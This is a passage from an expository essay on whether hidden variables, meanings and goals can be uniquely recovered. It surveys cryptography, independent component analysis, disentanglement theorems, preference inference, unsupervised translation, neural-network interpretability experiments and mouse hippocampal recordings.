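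If the original text is a string of random letters, D is zero and no amount of text is enough, because every key gives an equally plausible message. The codebreaker succeeds by knowing English. Someone who knew no English could still see which symbols were common and where they repeated, but could not turn them into letters. Shannon thought codebreakers could usually manage with rough estimates of which messages were likely, since only extreme errors would make much difference. But such estimates would be too uncertain to mean anything for messages between Martian invaders.

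Shannon also used the unicity distance to judge disputed solutions, such as the ciphers that some people claimed to find in Shakespeare's plays. We can trust a proposed key if it makes sense of a text much longer than the unicity distance, but if the text is about that length or shorter, the solver may have read the message into it. For the same reason, we should be wary of a flexible decoder that makes sense of a short brain recording.

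### Separating mixed signals

A cipher uses separate symbols that each stand for one letter, but an internal state is usually a list of numbers, each of which may depend on several things at once. The standard mathematical approach to separating these influences is independent component analysis (ICA).

Suppose two people talk at the same time in a room with two microphones. If s₁ and s₂ are the voices, the recordings might be

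x₁ = 0.8s₁ + 0.3s₂
x₂ = 0.4s₁ + 0.9s₂.

The observer has only x₁ and x₂ and wants to recover the voices. ICA assumes that the sources are statistically independent, that the mixing is linear, and that at most one source has a Gaussian (bell curve) distribution. Hyvärinen and Oja (2000) explain in *Independent Component Analysis*, a standard tutorial, that a sum of independent signals tends to look more Gaussian than the signals themselves. An algorithm can therefore try different weighted sums of the recordings and keep the ones that look least Gaussian. These will be the original voices up to order and scale, so the observer can't tell which voice is "first" or distinguish a loud voice far from the microphones from a quiet one nearby.

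To see why the bell curve causes trouble, take two independent Gaussian sources with mean 0 and variance 1. Their joint density is

p(s₁, s₂) = (1/2π) exp(−(s₁² + s₂²)/2).

This depends only on s₁² + s₂², the squared distance from the centre, so a plot of many samples is a round cloud. Rotating the cloud by 45 degrees gives two new variables, (s₁ − s₂)/√2 and (s₁ + s₂)/√2. Each is an equal mixture of the original sources, but the cloud looks the same and the new variables are also independent. The observer cannot tell the sources from these mixtures, or from the result of any other rotation.

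Now suppose each source is equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1. The samples fill a square, and rotating it by 45 degrees produces a diamond. At the corner where the first new variable reaches its maximum, the second must be zero. The new variables are therefore not independent, and the observer can reject them. Only quarter turns and reflections leave the square unchanged, and these merely swap the sources or reverse their signs.

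Similarly, in a linear model, an observer cannot tell from Gaussian data alone which of two variables influences the other, but can tell from non-Gaussian data, as Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti explain in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023).

These results all require linear mixing. Hyvärinen and Pajunen, in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* (1998; fuller version 1999), proved that if the mixing can be any function, there are always infinitely many solutions. For example, people's heights and weights are not independent, because tall people tend to be heavier. But if we replace each person's weight with its percentile among people of the same height, the percentile is independent of height, and the two numbers together still determine the weight. An observer who looked only for independence would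 conclude that height was one of the true sources. If we instead replaced height with its percentile among people of the same weight, the observer would conclude that weight was a true source. The shapes of the distributions no longer help either, because a nonlinear function can give any continuous variable any distribution.

### The impossibility theorem for disentangled representations

In the 2010s, many researchers trained neural networks on unlabelled images, hoping to obtain "disentangled" representations, in which each number tracks one factor, such as an object's position or colour. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that learning such representations from unlabelled data alone is impossible in general.

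Their theorem shows that, for two or more independent hidden variables z, there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f for which f(z) has the same distribution as z, even though every component of f(z) depends on every component of z. A model that generates images from f(z) can therefore produce the same images, equally often, as one that generates them from z. A method given only the images cannot determine which set of variables to recover, so it must be wrong about at least one of the two models.

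The proof uses the round Gaussian cloud. Suppose an object's position and size are independent and equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, and that in one image the position is 0.9 and the size is 0.5. We first convert these values to the corresponding points on a bell curve, 1.28 and 0. Rotating by 45 degrees gives 0.91 and 0.91, and converting back gives 0.82 and 0.82. Doing this for every image gives two new variables that are also independent and evenly spread from 0 to 1, but each mixes position with size. We couldn't use such a rotation on the square in the previous example because the mixing had to be linear, but here we can bend the square into a round cloud, rotate it, and bend it back.

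Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods, six settings for each method, 50 random seeds and seven sets of mostly simple images. The methods were all variants of the variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a few numbers and reconstructs it from them. The researchers knew the true factors behind the images and scored the models against them. On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variation in scores, and method and setting together explained 59%. The rest came from the random seed, which should not matter if the data determine the answer.

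Some of the models did well, but the researchers found no reliable way to identify them without labels. Measures that need no labels, such as how accurately a model reconstructs its images, did not consistently track the scores. The researchers also tried reusing a method and setting that had scored best on one random seed. On a new seed with the same images and scoring method, this matched or beat a random choice 80.7% of the time. The figure fell to 59.3% with different images, and to 54.9%, little better than chance, when the scoring method also differed.

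The experiment tested methods from 2018 using artificial images, and later methods may do better. The theorem doesn't depend on the method, but it allows for success when the data have special structure and the method is suited to it. Most later work has looked for such structure.

### Assumptions that restore uniqueness

One solution is to give the observer a second variable u with each observation, such as the time of the recording, the previous observation or a rough category. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019) use this approach in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*. They require the hidden variables to be independent of one another once u is known, and their distributions to change with u in enough different ways.

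The Gaussian sources show how this can help, even in the linear case. Suppose the first source has variance 4 by day and 1 by night, and the second has variance 1 by day and 4 by night. If we rotate them by 45 degrees, the new variables have a covariance of (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5 by day and −1.5 by night, so they are not independent. An observer who knows which samples came from the day can reject that rotation. Data from the day alone would not be enough, because unequal variances could result from the mixing.

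For nonlinear mixing, the theorem needs more conditions. With two Gaussian sources whose means and variances both change, it requires at least five suitably different values of u. The observer can then recover the sources, but not their order, and the scale of each may be distorted separately, so a variable that tracks temperature might come out as the logarithm of temperature. An earlier paper, *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (2018), gives a practical method. It trains a network to distinguish real pairs of x and u from pairs with u shuffled, and the features that the network learns for this task reveal the sources.

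This gives the observer much less help than full labels would. The observer needs to know only that two samples came from different conditions, not what those conditions were. Brain recordings nearly always include timestamps, so some side information is often available. However, the sources may not be independent once the time is known.

Restricting the mixing can also restore uniqueness. *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2022) proves that it is enough for the mixing to be a conformal map, which can bend and stretch space but preserves the angle at which any two curves cross. This is a severe restriction, and there is no obvious reason for a brain or a language model to satisfy it.

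Sparse connections are more plausible. *Generalizing Nonlinear ICA Beyond Structural Sparsity* (2023) builds on an assumption about which sources affect which measurements: for every source, there must be some set of measurements that have only that source in common. For example, suppose measurement 1 depends on sources A and C, measurement 2 on A and B, and measurement 3 on B and C. Measurements 1 and 2 share only A, 2 and 3 share only B, and 1 and 3 share only C. Mixing up the sources would generally add connections, so the observer can look for the solution with the fewest. The 2023 paper extends the approach to cases in which only some sources meet this condition, or in which some depend on each other. (Sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to look for features in language models, assume instead that few features are active at a time.)

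More recent work has tried to do without statistical independence, which is rare in practice. Cows and grass, for instance, tend to appear in the same photographs. *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) separates hidden factors by how they act on the data rather than by how often they occur together. If cows and grass affect different pixels, that may be enough to separate them.

Another option is to use pairs of observations that differ in only a few respects. Joshi and colleagues describe a method that does this with texts, without knowing which concepts differ between them. Under the method's assumptions, the observer can recover the concepts that vary, up to order and scale. But if sentiment and topic always change together in the available pairs, no analysis of those pairs will separate them.

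Even where these theorems apply, the recovered variables come without names, so the observer still has to find out what each one represents.

### Inferring what an agent wants

The proofs so far concern what a system represents about the world. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) obtained a particularly discouraging result about inferring goals in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. Their observer sees only a person's behaviour, but can predict what that person will do in every situation.

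We can describe a person by a reward function R, which specifies how much the person values each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns rewards into behaviour. The planner includes the person's biases and mistakes. The observer knows the behaviour, p(R), and wants to infer p and R from it. Without assumptions about the planner, any reward function will fit, because we can always invent a planner that turns it into the observed behaviour.

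Suppose a woman always chooses cake over salad. She may prefer cake and be good at getting what she wants. Or she may prefer salad and reliably choose whatever she likes least. In symbols, we can define a reversed planner −p by −p(R) = p(−R). Then

−p(−R) = p(R),

so the reversed planner with the reversed reward produces identical behaviour in every situation. Further observation cannot help.

The usual remedy is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and its reward. Reversing an explanation adds two minus signs, which is almost nothing, so the reversed explanation is about as simple as the original. Some absurd explanations are also close to the simplest possible. In one, the person wants nothing and follows fixed habits. In another, the person values doing exactly what they do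 in each situation, so they never make a mistake.

A realistic account of a person is probably more complicated than either of these. In one experiment, people offered more or less for goods depending on the last digits of their social security numbers. A full account would have to specify how strong this effect was, for which goods and in which people. Armstrong and Mindermann argue informally that the realistic account is more complicated, but they do not prove it. The results also depend on the programming language, since we could design one in which the true explanation is very short. They assume a language in which operations such as reversing a sign are short.

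Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs what they call normative assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. One candidate is Chalmers's principle that a system tends to do what it believes will bring about what it desires. This rules out the explanation that a woman always defeats her own purposes, but not the explanation that she values whatever she does, because the second explanation satisfies the principle perfectly.

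An observer who can also record internal states has more evidence than this theorem assumes. If activity in some part of the system rises and falls with the outcomes the system expects, we might be able to see where the planning goes wrong. We would still have to determine whether high activity there meant a good outcome or a bad one.

### Learning meaning from text

Bender and Koller's argument about the octopus also has a mathematical counterpart. They had claimed that a system could not learn what programs do by reading code alone. Critics replied that code often contains tests, such as a line asserting that x equals 3, and that programmers usually write assertions that are true. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) studied how much a learner could learn from such assertions. Their learner can check whether any two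 expressions have the same value in a given context, and always receives a correct answer.

If every expression has the same value wherever it appears, as in simple arithmetic, the learner succeeds. To process "2+2", it goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, queries whether each one equals "2+2", and returns the position of the first that does. It returns the same position for "3+1", so comparing positions always shows which expressions are equal. Merrill and colleagues count this as emulating meaning, because it reproduces the relation of equality among the values. The learner has in that sense recovered a relational structure, but it has not connected the string "4" with four apples.

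If expressions can change their value with context, the learner may fail. Merrill and colleagues construct a family of languages that differ only in a secret number M, which may be infinite. Programs in these languages test whether a number n is less than M. If the learner has tried every n up to a million and found them all less than M, then M could still be either 1,000,001 or infinite. Any finite set of questions can leave this uncertainty, so no procedure gives the right answer for every program in all of these languages.

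This second result seems to have limited practical importance, because it requires perfect performance on arbitrarily large numbers, which people don't achieve either. Merrill and colleagues note that if n has a known upper limit, the learner can find M efficiently by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about 20 questions for a limit of a million. They expect natural languages to be harder but don't claim to have proved anything about them.

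### Translating without a dictionary

Unlike Merrill's learner, a translator already knows one of the two languages. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022), in *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, consider how someone could translate sperm whale calls into English without any translated examples. They define a correct translation as the one a hypothetical mermaid fluent in both languages would give. If whales discuss something English has no words for, she might have to say "something about echolocation".

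The method uses recordings and a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible English translation. A language model could supply the prior. Goldwasser and colleagues found that GPT-3 assigned a calf nursing from its mother over 1,000 times the probability of one nursing from its father. The method chooses the candidate translator whose translations are the most plausible overall.

They illustrate the idea with three Welsh sentences about which sea animals eat which, and four similar sentences in English. "Bwytaodd" appears in every Welsh sentence, so it probably means "eat". "Siarc" appears twice in one sentence, and the only animal named twice in an English sentence is the shark, which eats other sharks. "Eog" is the other animal that "siarc" eats, so it must be salmon, and "bennog", which salmon eat, must be herring.

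In the mathematical version, the facts in each language form a network of links among concepts. If the whales have r concepts, English has n, each concept has about d links, the two networks agree to a degree α (from 0 to 1), and the observer has m sentences, then with high probability the fraction of sentences that the chosen translator gets wrong is at most of the order of

log n / (α²d) + (1/α) √(r log n / m).

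The second term shrinks as the observer collects more sentences, but the first doesn't, because two groups of concepts may have the same pattern of links, as in the three-state example with equal distances. The first term shrinks only if the languages agree more or have more links, so a rich language is easier to translate than a simple one. If the languages agree half as much, each concept needs four times as many links to compensate.

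A second model makes no assumption about the structure of the whales' language and relies instead on "common nonsense", texts that are implausible in either language because of how the world works. Suppose a tenth of all possible texts are nonsense. A translator that gets everything wrong has a probability of about 0.9 of producing no nonsense from one sentence, and about 0.9^m from m sentences. Eliminating 2¹⁰⁰ such translators would take about 660 sentences. The reasoning is much the same as Shannon's, with the nonsense providing the redundancy. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that translating without examples may not require much more data than translating with them.

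That conclusion depends on strong assumptions. The correct translator must be among the candidates, and the prior must not rule out true translations. A prior based on English text may poorly predict what whales talk about. The proofs also don't account for the time needed to find the best translator, and the number of candidates grows very quickly. An experiment that matched nine concepts against ten had 3,628,800 candidates.

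A later study, *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication* (2025), tried to translate codes that AI agents had invented while playing games about images, without using any example translations. The codes were easier to translate when the images were more varied, which fits the prediction about rich languages.

Goldwasser and colleagues also raise a possibility similar to Putnam's, that two speakers might talk through a faulty translator and both find the conversation perfectly natural. Their theorems imply that this becomes unlikely as the language gets richer, provided the candidate translators are simple enough. Putnam's shuffle does not have to meet this simplicity condition.

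### Whether real systems meet the assumptions

None of these proofs shows that a brain or a language model satisfies the proof's assumptions. Most of the assumptions concern the hidden variables, so unlabelled data can test them only indirectly. For example, the linear ICA model must be wrong if no linear transformation of the data produces independent components. Finding such a transformation does not prove the model right, because different variables, mixed nonlinearly, could have produced the same data.

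Real systems are also likely to meet the assumptions only approximately. A source that is almost Gaussian is identifiable in theory, but the observer may need an impractical amount of data to separate it from another. Proofs of identifiability usually assume unlimited data and give little information about how the error grows when an assumption is slightly false. Goldwasser and colleagues do allow for limited data and partial agreement, but only for randomly generated languages that they describe as unlike natural ones.

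It is unclear whether a language model has a definite set of hidden variables to recover. The theorems usually assume that a fixed list of factors generated the data, as position and size might generate a simple image. Nobody knows the corresponding list for ordinary text. Joshi and colleagues point out that interpretability researchers have no true concept labels, and suggest asking instead which distinctions the available observations and experiments can reveal. To find out whether a method recovers the right variables when its assumptions are only roughly true, researchers have to test it on systems whose contents they already know.

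## Tests on systems whose contents are already known

A network that reads handwritten digits has ten output units, one for each digit, and whoever trained it knows which is which. A researcher can hide the units' labels, apply a method for recovering them, and count how many the method gets right. Researchers can run similar tests on computer chips, since engineers know what every part does, and on networks trained on sequences from a process that the researchers wrote.

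### Naming the output units of a digit reader

Lässig trained small networks on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each network takes the 784 pixels of an image as input and has two middle layers of 50 units and ten output units, one of which indicates the answer. A thousand networks had standard training, and another thousand had dropout, which switches off a random 20% of the middle units at each training step. A further thousand kept their random starting weights as a baseline.

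Each output unit has 50 incoming weights, the strengths of its connections from the layer before. Lässig shuffled the ten units and compared their weights by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Ten units have 45 such similarities, and the observer must name the units from these alone. (These are relations among connections, not among patterns of activity, but Lässig argues that the two are closely linked in networks this simple.)

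The first method is a larger version of the three-state matching. It averages the similarities in five reference networks whose units already have names. For each of ten test networks, it then tries all 10! = 3,628,800 orderings of the units and keeps the one that is closest to the reference, as measured by

d(σ) = √( Σ (G(i, j) − T(σ(i), σ(j)))² ).

Here G(i, j) is the average similarity between the units for digits i and j, T contains the similarities in the test network, and σ(i) is the test unit that the ordering assigns to digit i. The second method is a learned decoder, a small neural network that Lässig trained on 800 labelled digit readers and tested on 200 others. Guessing would be correct for 10% of the units.

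| Digit readers | Matching | Learned decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout training | 100% | 75% |
| Standard training | 38% | 25% |
| No training | 12% | 10% |

In a network trained with dropout, the correct ordering fitted the reference clearly better than any other, while in a standard network many wrong orderings fitted almost as well. An observer could not have predicted this difference from the networks' performance, because both kinds read digits about equally well. Lässig suggests that dropout prevents an output unit from relying on a few middle units, so that similar digits end up with similar weights.

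The learned decoder did worse than matching despite having 160 times as many labelled networks. Matching named every unit in the dropout networks from the same similarities, so the decoder's errors there can't be due to missing information. Since a method can miss information that is present, a better one might name more than 38% of the units in the standard networks.

The whole pattern of similarities mattered. The decoder's accuracy fell substantially when it received only the nine similarities involving the unit in question. Matching does no better than chance with two units, but it improved as Lässig added more units.

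### From accuracy to ambiguity

Lässig converts these accuracies into ambiguity using Fano's inequality, which limits how much uncertainty can remain when a method guesses correctly with probability A among K options:

H ≤ h(A) + (1 − A) log₂(K − 1), where h(A) = −A log₂ A − (1 − A) log₂(1 − A).

The first term is the uncertainty about whether the guess is right. The second allows for the other K − 1 possibilities when it is wrong. For the standard networks, A is 0.383 and K is 10, so

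H ≤ 0.960 + 0.617 × 3.170 = 2.916 bits.

With ten equally likely digits, the uncertainty starts at log₂ 10 = 3.322 bits. The similarities therefore reduce it by at least 1 − 2.916/3.322 = 0.122, or about 12%. For the dropout networks the reduction is 100%, so no ambiguity remains. But that figure comes from only ten test networks, and a method that fails on 10% of networks would still have about a 35% chance of getting all ten right.

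Lässig also tried to locate the input units, each of which receives one pixel. The 784 units have far too many possible orderings to search, so only the learned decoder could be used. It predicted only each pixel's distance from the centre of the image, with an R² of 0.844 for standard networks (it explained 84% of the variation) and 0.695 for dropout networks. Most pixels share that distance with at least seven others, so even perfect predictions would not distinguish top from bottom or left from right. The task may also have been easier because handwritten digits rarely reach the edge of the image, and training hardly changes the weights from pixels that are always blank.

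The corresponding reduction in ambiguity, 0.654, is not comparable with the figures for digits, because this kind of score depends on the unit of measurement when the quantity is continuous, as distance is. Lässig rescaled the distances to have a variance of 1. If we measure them in pixels instead, the same R² gives a score of about 0.33.

### What the observer was given

The digit experiment shows that an observer can name the units of a new network without any labels from that network. The names came from the reference networks, which supplied 50 labels for matching and 8,000 for the decoder. The observer also knew that each of the ten units stood for a different digit. In the notation introduced earlier, the experiment measures H(I|R,C), with the reference networks as part of the context C.

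If someone had swapped the labels 3 and 7 in all five reference networks, the matching would have fitted just as well, but it would have swapped those labels in every test network too. The similarities determine which units correspond across networks, but the observer has to learn what those units represent from another source.

The result also depends on how consistently training produces the same pattern. A network could have a distinctive set of similarities, but if they were unlike those in the reference networks, matching would do no better than chance. The score therefore describes a network in relation to the reference networks. This matters for Lässig's larger argument about consciousness, which explores the view that a brain state must determine its own content without help from other brains.

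Lässig replies that these decoders, unlike the JPEG format, discover structure already in the networks. That seems right, because nobody specified how the networks should arrange their weights, and the pattern recurs in networks that are new to the decoder. But an observer can discover a recurring pattern without learning what its parts are called.

The second part of the reply is that an observer may also be able to recover the context. A decoder could tell whether a network had been trained on MNIST or on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images, with 99.8% accuracy for dropout networks and 84.3% for standard ones. This removes one assumption, but the decoder had learned from labelled examples of both datasets and would have had to choose one of them even for a network trained on X-rays. Its answer therefore supplies at most one bit of context.

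Matching worked well across three network designs, with two middle layers of 50 units, two of 25, or one of 100, so an observer evidently doesn't need to know a network's exact design. However, all three were small networks that read digits, and the reference networks still had labels.

### Brain-research methods applied to a computer chip

Lässig's observer had ten possible answers to choose from, but neuroscientists often have no such list. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested whether standard methods of brain research could reveal how a simple chip works. They used a simulation of the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor, that reproduces the state of each of its 3,510 transistors. The simulated chip ran the opening of three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, which stood in for an animal's behaviour.

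We know what a good explanation of this chip looks like. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, and a decoder circuit turns the instruction into control signals. These signals direct numbers from small stores, called registers, to an arithmetic unit. The arithmetic unit contains adders made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to see how much of this hierarchy their analyses would recover.

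"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes disabling a chip's transistors one at a time and checking whether each of three video games still produced its first picture. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference. Disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games, and 186 transistors were necessary for only one game. Those 186 perform simple operations that one game happened to need during the test and the others did not, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the chip has Donkey Kong transistors.

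Next, they treated each transistor's switch from off to on as a neuron's "spike" and looked for transistors that responded to the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few showed strong preferences, but none of the five they examined was directly involved in setting the brightness. The preferences probably reflected differences between stages of the game, which happened to change along with brightness, as in the red apples example.

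Other analyses produced results that resembled findings about brains. Average activity in different regions of the chip had distinctive rhythms, a by-product of the computation. Another method tested whether past activity in one region helped predict later activity in another. It found some real connections, such as the registers' influence on the accumulator, the register that holds the results of arithmetic. For Pitfall, it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. A clustering algorithm sorted transistors into "types" by their wiring. Some of these groups corresponded to real roles in the circuit, but physically the chip has only one type of transistor.

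The most successful analysis reduced the activity of all the transistors to six underlying signals. One closely followed the chip's clock, and another followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Jonas and Kording recognised these two by comparing the six signals with 25 they already knew from the chip's design, and someone without those known signals would have been unable to explain any of the six. They had also chosen the number six by hand because it gave the most interpretable results.

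Jonas and Kording had far more data than any neuroscientist has about a brain. They knew the complete wiring, recorded every transistor, could disable any part and had labels for what was on the screen. But their methods used no information about what kinds of parts a computer might have. They note that they could have searched for adders if they had known about them. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) likewise concludes that the study lacked "not data but a prior theory" of which structures do what.

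Some neuroscientists thought the comparison was unfair. Terrence Sejnowski called it "provocative, but misleading" in Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*. Brains are more variable and more redundant than chips, and they change their own wiring as they learn. Most of these differences seem to make a brain harder to interpret. A more serious difference is that the 6502 is a general-purpose machine that can run any program, whereas evolution has specialised parts of the brain for particular tasks. We would not expect to find a transistor dedicated to Donkey Kong, but a brain region that mainly processes faces is quite possible. Jonas and Kording concede that studying the preferences of individual units is arguably more justified in brains than in chips.

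Michael Lewicki, who studies neural processing, told Communications of the ACM that one group's failure doesn't mean a whole field would fail if it had decades to develop specialised tools. Jonas and Kording used fairly basic versions of the methods and recorded only the start of each game. They agree that experiments isolating one operation, such as running the same sum repeatedly, would have been more informative. But an experimenter would have to guess that the chip does sums before designing such a test.

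Jonas and Kording also had no agreed measure of success. Lässig could count correct names, but they had to judge whether their results amounted to understanding. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) cites their work as evidence that the field needs a formal definition of its goal.

### Predicting what a network's states should look like

One theory specifies what to search for in networks that learn to predict sequences. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) used it to predict how activations are arranged in transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

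Their training data came from hidden Markov models, which move at random among hidden states and emit a symbol at each step. One simple example repeatedly emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit. The hidden state is the position in this cycle. Someone who starts reading at an unknown point should consider all three positions equally likely.

Suppose the first symbol the reader sees is a 1. It could be the fixed 1, with probability 1/3, or a random bit that came up 1, with probability 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. The fixed 1 is twice as likely, so the reader should be 2/3 confident that the random bit comes next and 1/3 confident that the 0 does. If the next symbol is also a 1, that second 1 must be the random bit, and the reader knows where the process is.

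A set of probabilities like this is called a belief state. The general rule for updating it is

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**),

where η is the current belief and x is the new symbol. T⁽ˣ⁾ gives the probability of emitting x while moving from each hidden state to each other one. Multiplying by **1**, a column of ones, adds up the new values, so that dividing by the result makes them sum to 1.

When a process has three hidden states, we can plot every belief about which state it is in as a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one state. For a process called Mess3, the possible beliefs form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on Mess3. They then fitted a two-dimensional projection of its 64-dimensional activations to the correct beliefs, and the projection showed the fractal.

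A search through 64 dimensions might find a desired shape by chance, so the experiment included controls. A projection fitted to 20% of the data still showed the fractal in the remaining 80%. When the pairing of beliefs with inputs was shuffled, the points collapsed into the centre of the triangle.

In a second process, two random bits determine every third bit. Different beliefs about this process often imply the same probabilities for the next symbol, so a network could represent those probabilities without distinguishing the beliefs. Distances between the transformer's states corresponded closely to distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95) and much less closely to distances between next-symbol probabilities (R² = 0.31). This arrangement appeared only in the combined activations from all layers.

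Because the researchers in these experiments knew the process, they knew to use the correct belief for each input as a label, and they could calculate it. Without that knowledge, few people would have thought to look for a fractal. Still, the theory identifies hidden states only by what they predict. Infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same sequences, and Shai and colleagues expect transformers to reflect the smallest. Mess3's three states are also symmetric, so the triangle looks the same after a third of a turn. An observer has to know which symbols went into the network to identify the corners.

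The fractal can also appear without labelled beliefs. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, plotted the directions in which a transformer's activations varied most and found the expected fractal in the final layer. They found a different fractal at an earlier stage, after attention, the step that combines information from different positions in the sequence. Ideal updating takes account of how the symbols interact, but attention in their one-layer network could only add up a separate contribution from each. When they included this restriction in the equations, they could also predict the second fractal. An observer who knew about ideal prediction but not about attention would have looked for the wrong shape at the earlier stage.

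Theory can also predict how many dimensions a network will use. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined five independent processes into one stream of symbols. Beliefs about each process vary in two dimensions. A network that tracked every combination of hidden states would need 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while one that tracked the processes separately would need 5 × 2 = 10. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation. An observer can count dimensions without labels, but to find out which dimensions belonged to which process, the researchers used the correct beliefs, or inputs in which they varied one process at a time.

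### Searching for belief states in ordinary language

Nobody can calculate the correct beliefs for ordinary text, because nobody knows the process that generates it. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) develops a search that does not use them. It groups related features of a network's activations and checks whether each group forms a triangle or a similar shape with more corners. In a test on five known processes, the search found a separate group for each. With the best of many settings, the R² scores ranged from 0.31 to 0.89 and averaged 0.61. Levinson also needed the correct beliefs to match the groups to the processes.

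The search produced 13 candidate groups in Gemma-2-9B, a language model from Google. If a group represents a mixture of possibilities, the position within its triangle should predict the next word better than any single feature does. Five of the 13 passed this test, and none of three randomly assembled groups did. One of the five seemed to distinguish first, second and third person, but another language model almost never matched text from near the "second person" corner to that description. Levinson concludes that the search finds real structure but cannot show that the structure represents beliefs, because there are no correct beliefs to compare it with.

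Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, added one known hidden variable to otherwise ordinary text. A language model wrote 400,000 short documents while Jerpelea pushed its activations in one of eight directions, ordered in a ring. From one word or word fragment to the next, the active direction switched to one of its two neighbours 5% of the time and otherwise stayed the same. Jerpelea then trained a smaller model on the documents alone.

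A linear decoder identified the active direction from the smaller model's activations 57.7% of the time. An ideal observer who knew the ring and exactly how each direction affected the writing would have been right 76.2% of the time. Most of the decoder's accuracy did not depend on the ring, since accuracy was still about 52% for a model trained on text with jumps between any two directions.

Jerpelea also averaged the smaller model's activations for each of the eight directions. The averages formed a ring in the correct order, but this was misleading. Each switch is to a neighbouring direction, and the activations just after it may still carry traces of the previous one. That alone would pull neighbouring averages together and create a ring. When Jerpelea used only the text before the first switch in each document, the ring disappeared from the two main axes of variation.

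A more specific search found it again. Eight items can form a ring in 2,520 different orders, ignoring rotations and reflections. Jerpelea tested how well each order fitted the averages, and the true order fitted best. In models trained on unaltered text or on text with unrestricted jumps, it ranked near the middle. An observer who did not know the order could therefore have found it by trying all 2,520, but to calculate the eight averages they would still have needed to know which stretches of text shared the same direction.

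## Brain recordings decoded without matched behaviour

Neuroscientists have looked for similar structure in recordings from real brains. They have no complete record of what the neural activity represents, but they usually film the animal. They can analyse the activity without the film, then use the film to check what they found.

Rubin, Sheintuch and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing neural correlates of behavior without behavioral measurements*, tried this with mice that ran back and forth along a 96-centimetre track, collecting water at each end. Each mouse carried a miniature microscope that recorded flashes from a protein that glows when calcium enters an active neuron. In four mice, the microscope recorded from the hippocampus, where many neurons, called place cells, fire when the animal is at a particular location. In three others, it recorded from the anterior cingulate cortex, a part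 of the prefrontal cortex with no such well-known speciality. Each recording covered 452 to 603 neurons.

### From clusters to a position on the track

The researchers divided each recording into short intervals and noted which neurons were active in each. They represented each interval as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. An algorithm called Laplacian eigenmaps then reduced this space to a few dimensions while keeping similar patterns of activity close together.

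In the hippocampus, the points formed five dense clusters, and the activity moved between them in a repeating cycle. The activity visited one cluster twice in each cycle, and on closer inspection that cluster contained two separate groups of points, one for each visit. Principal component analysis (PCA), a common linear method that keeps the directions in which the data vary most, did not reveal the clusters, so finding them depended on an assumption about the form of the code.

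The researchers named the clusters only after comparing them with the film. Two corresponded to drinking at the left and right ends of the track, and two to turning around at those ends. The fifth corresponded to running, and its two groups to the two directions of travel.

Rubin and colleagues then examined each running group more closely. To estimate its dimension, they counted how many points lay within a distance r of a given point. If the data have dimension d, this number grows as

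N(r) ∝ r^d,

so doubling the distance doubles the count on a line and quadruples it on a surface. Both groups had a dimension of about one. Each also formed a single piece with no holes, which makes it a line. The activity moved along this line in a consistent order during each run, so the researchers could reconstruct a position on it from moment to moment, and this closely followed the mouse's position on the track.

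They could also plot each neuron's activity at each point on the line. They call this plot an internal tuning curve because it describes a neuron relative to the rest of the network, not to anything outside it. These curves resembled ordinary tuning curves, which plot a place cell's activity against the animal's measured location.

The neural data did not determine which end of the line was the left end of the track. The clusters for the two ends were placed symmetrically in the structure, much like states A and B in the tied example, so the researchers chose the orientation that matched the mouse's real position. The reconstruction therefore shows that the hippocampal activity contained the layout of the track, but an observer without the film could have decoded every run in the wrong direction.

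### A variable nobody was looking for

The prefrontal recordings also formed clusters, which the researchers named rearing, turning, start of run, end of run and drinking after looking at the behaviour. Drinking at the left end produced much the same prefrontal activity as drinking at the right end. Prefrontal activity went through its cycle twice in each round trip, whereas hippocampal activity did so once.

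During runs, the prefrontal activity again formed a line, but position on this line corresponded to how far the mouse had come since the start of its current run, in either direction. Rubin and colleagues call this the trajectory phase. It explained 0.67 of the variance in the activity, compared with 0.48 for elapsed time and 0.40 for speed and acceleration together. A decoder trained on runs in one direction could also decode the phase from runs in the other, but a decoder trained the same way on the hippocampal recordings could not.

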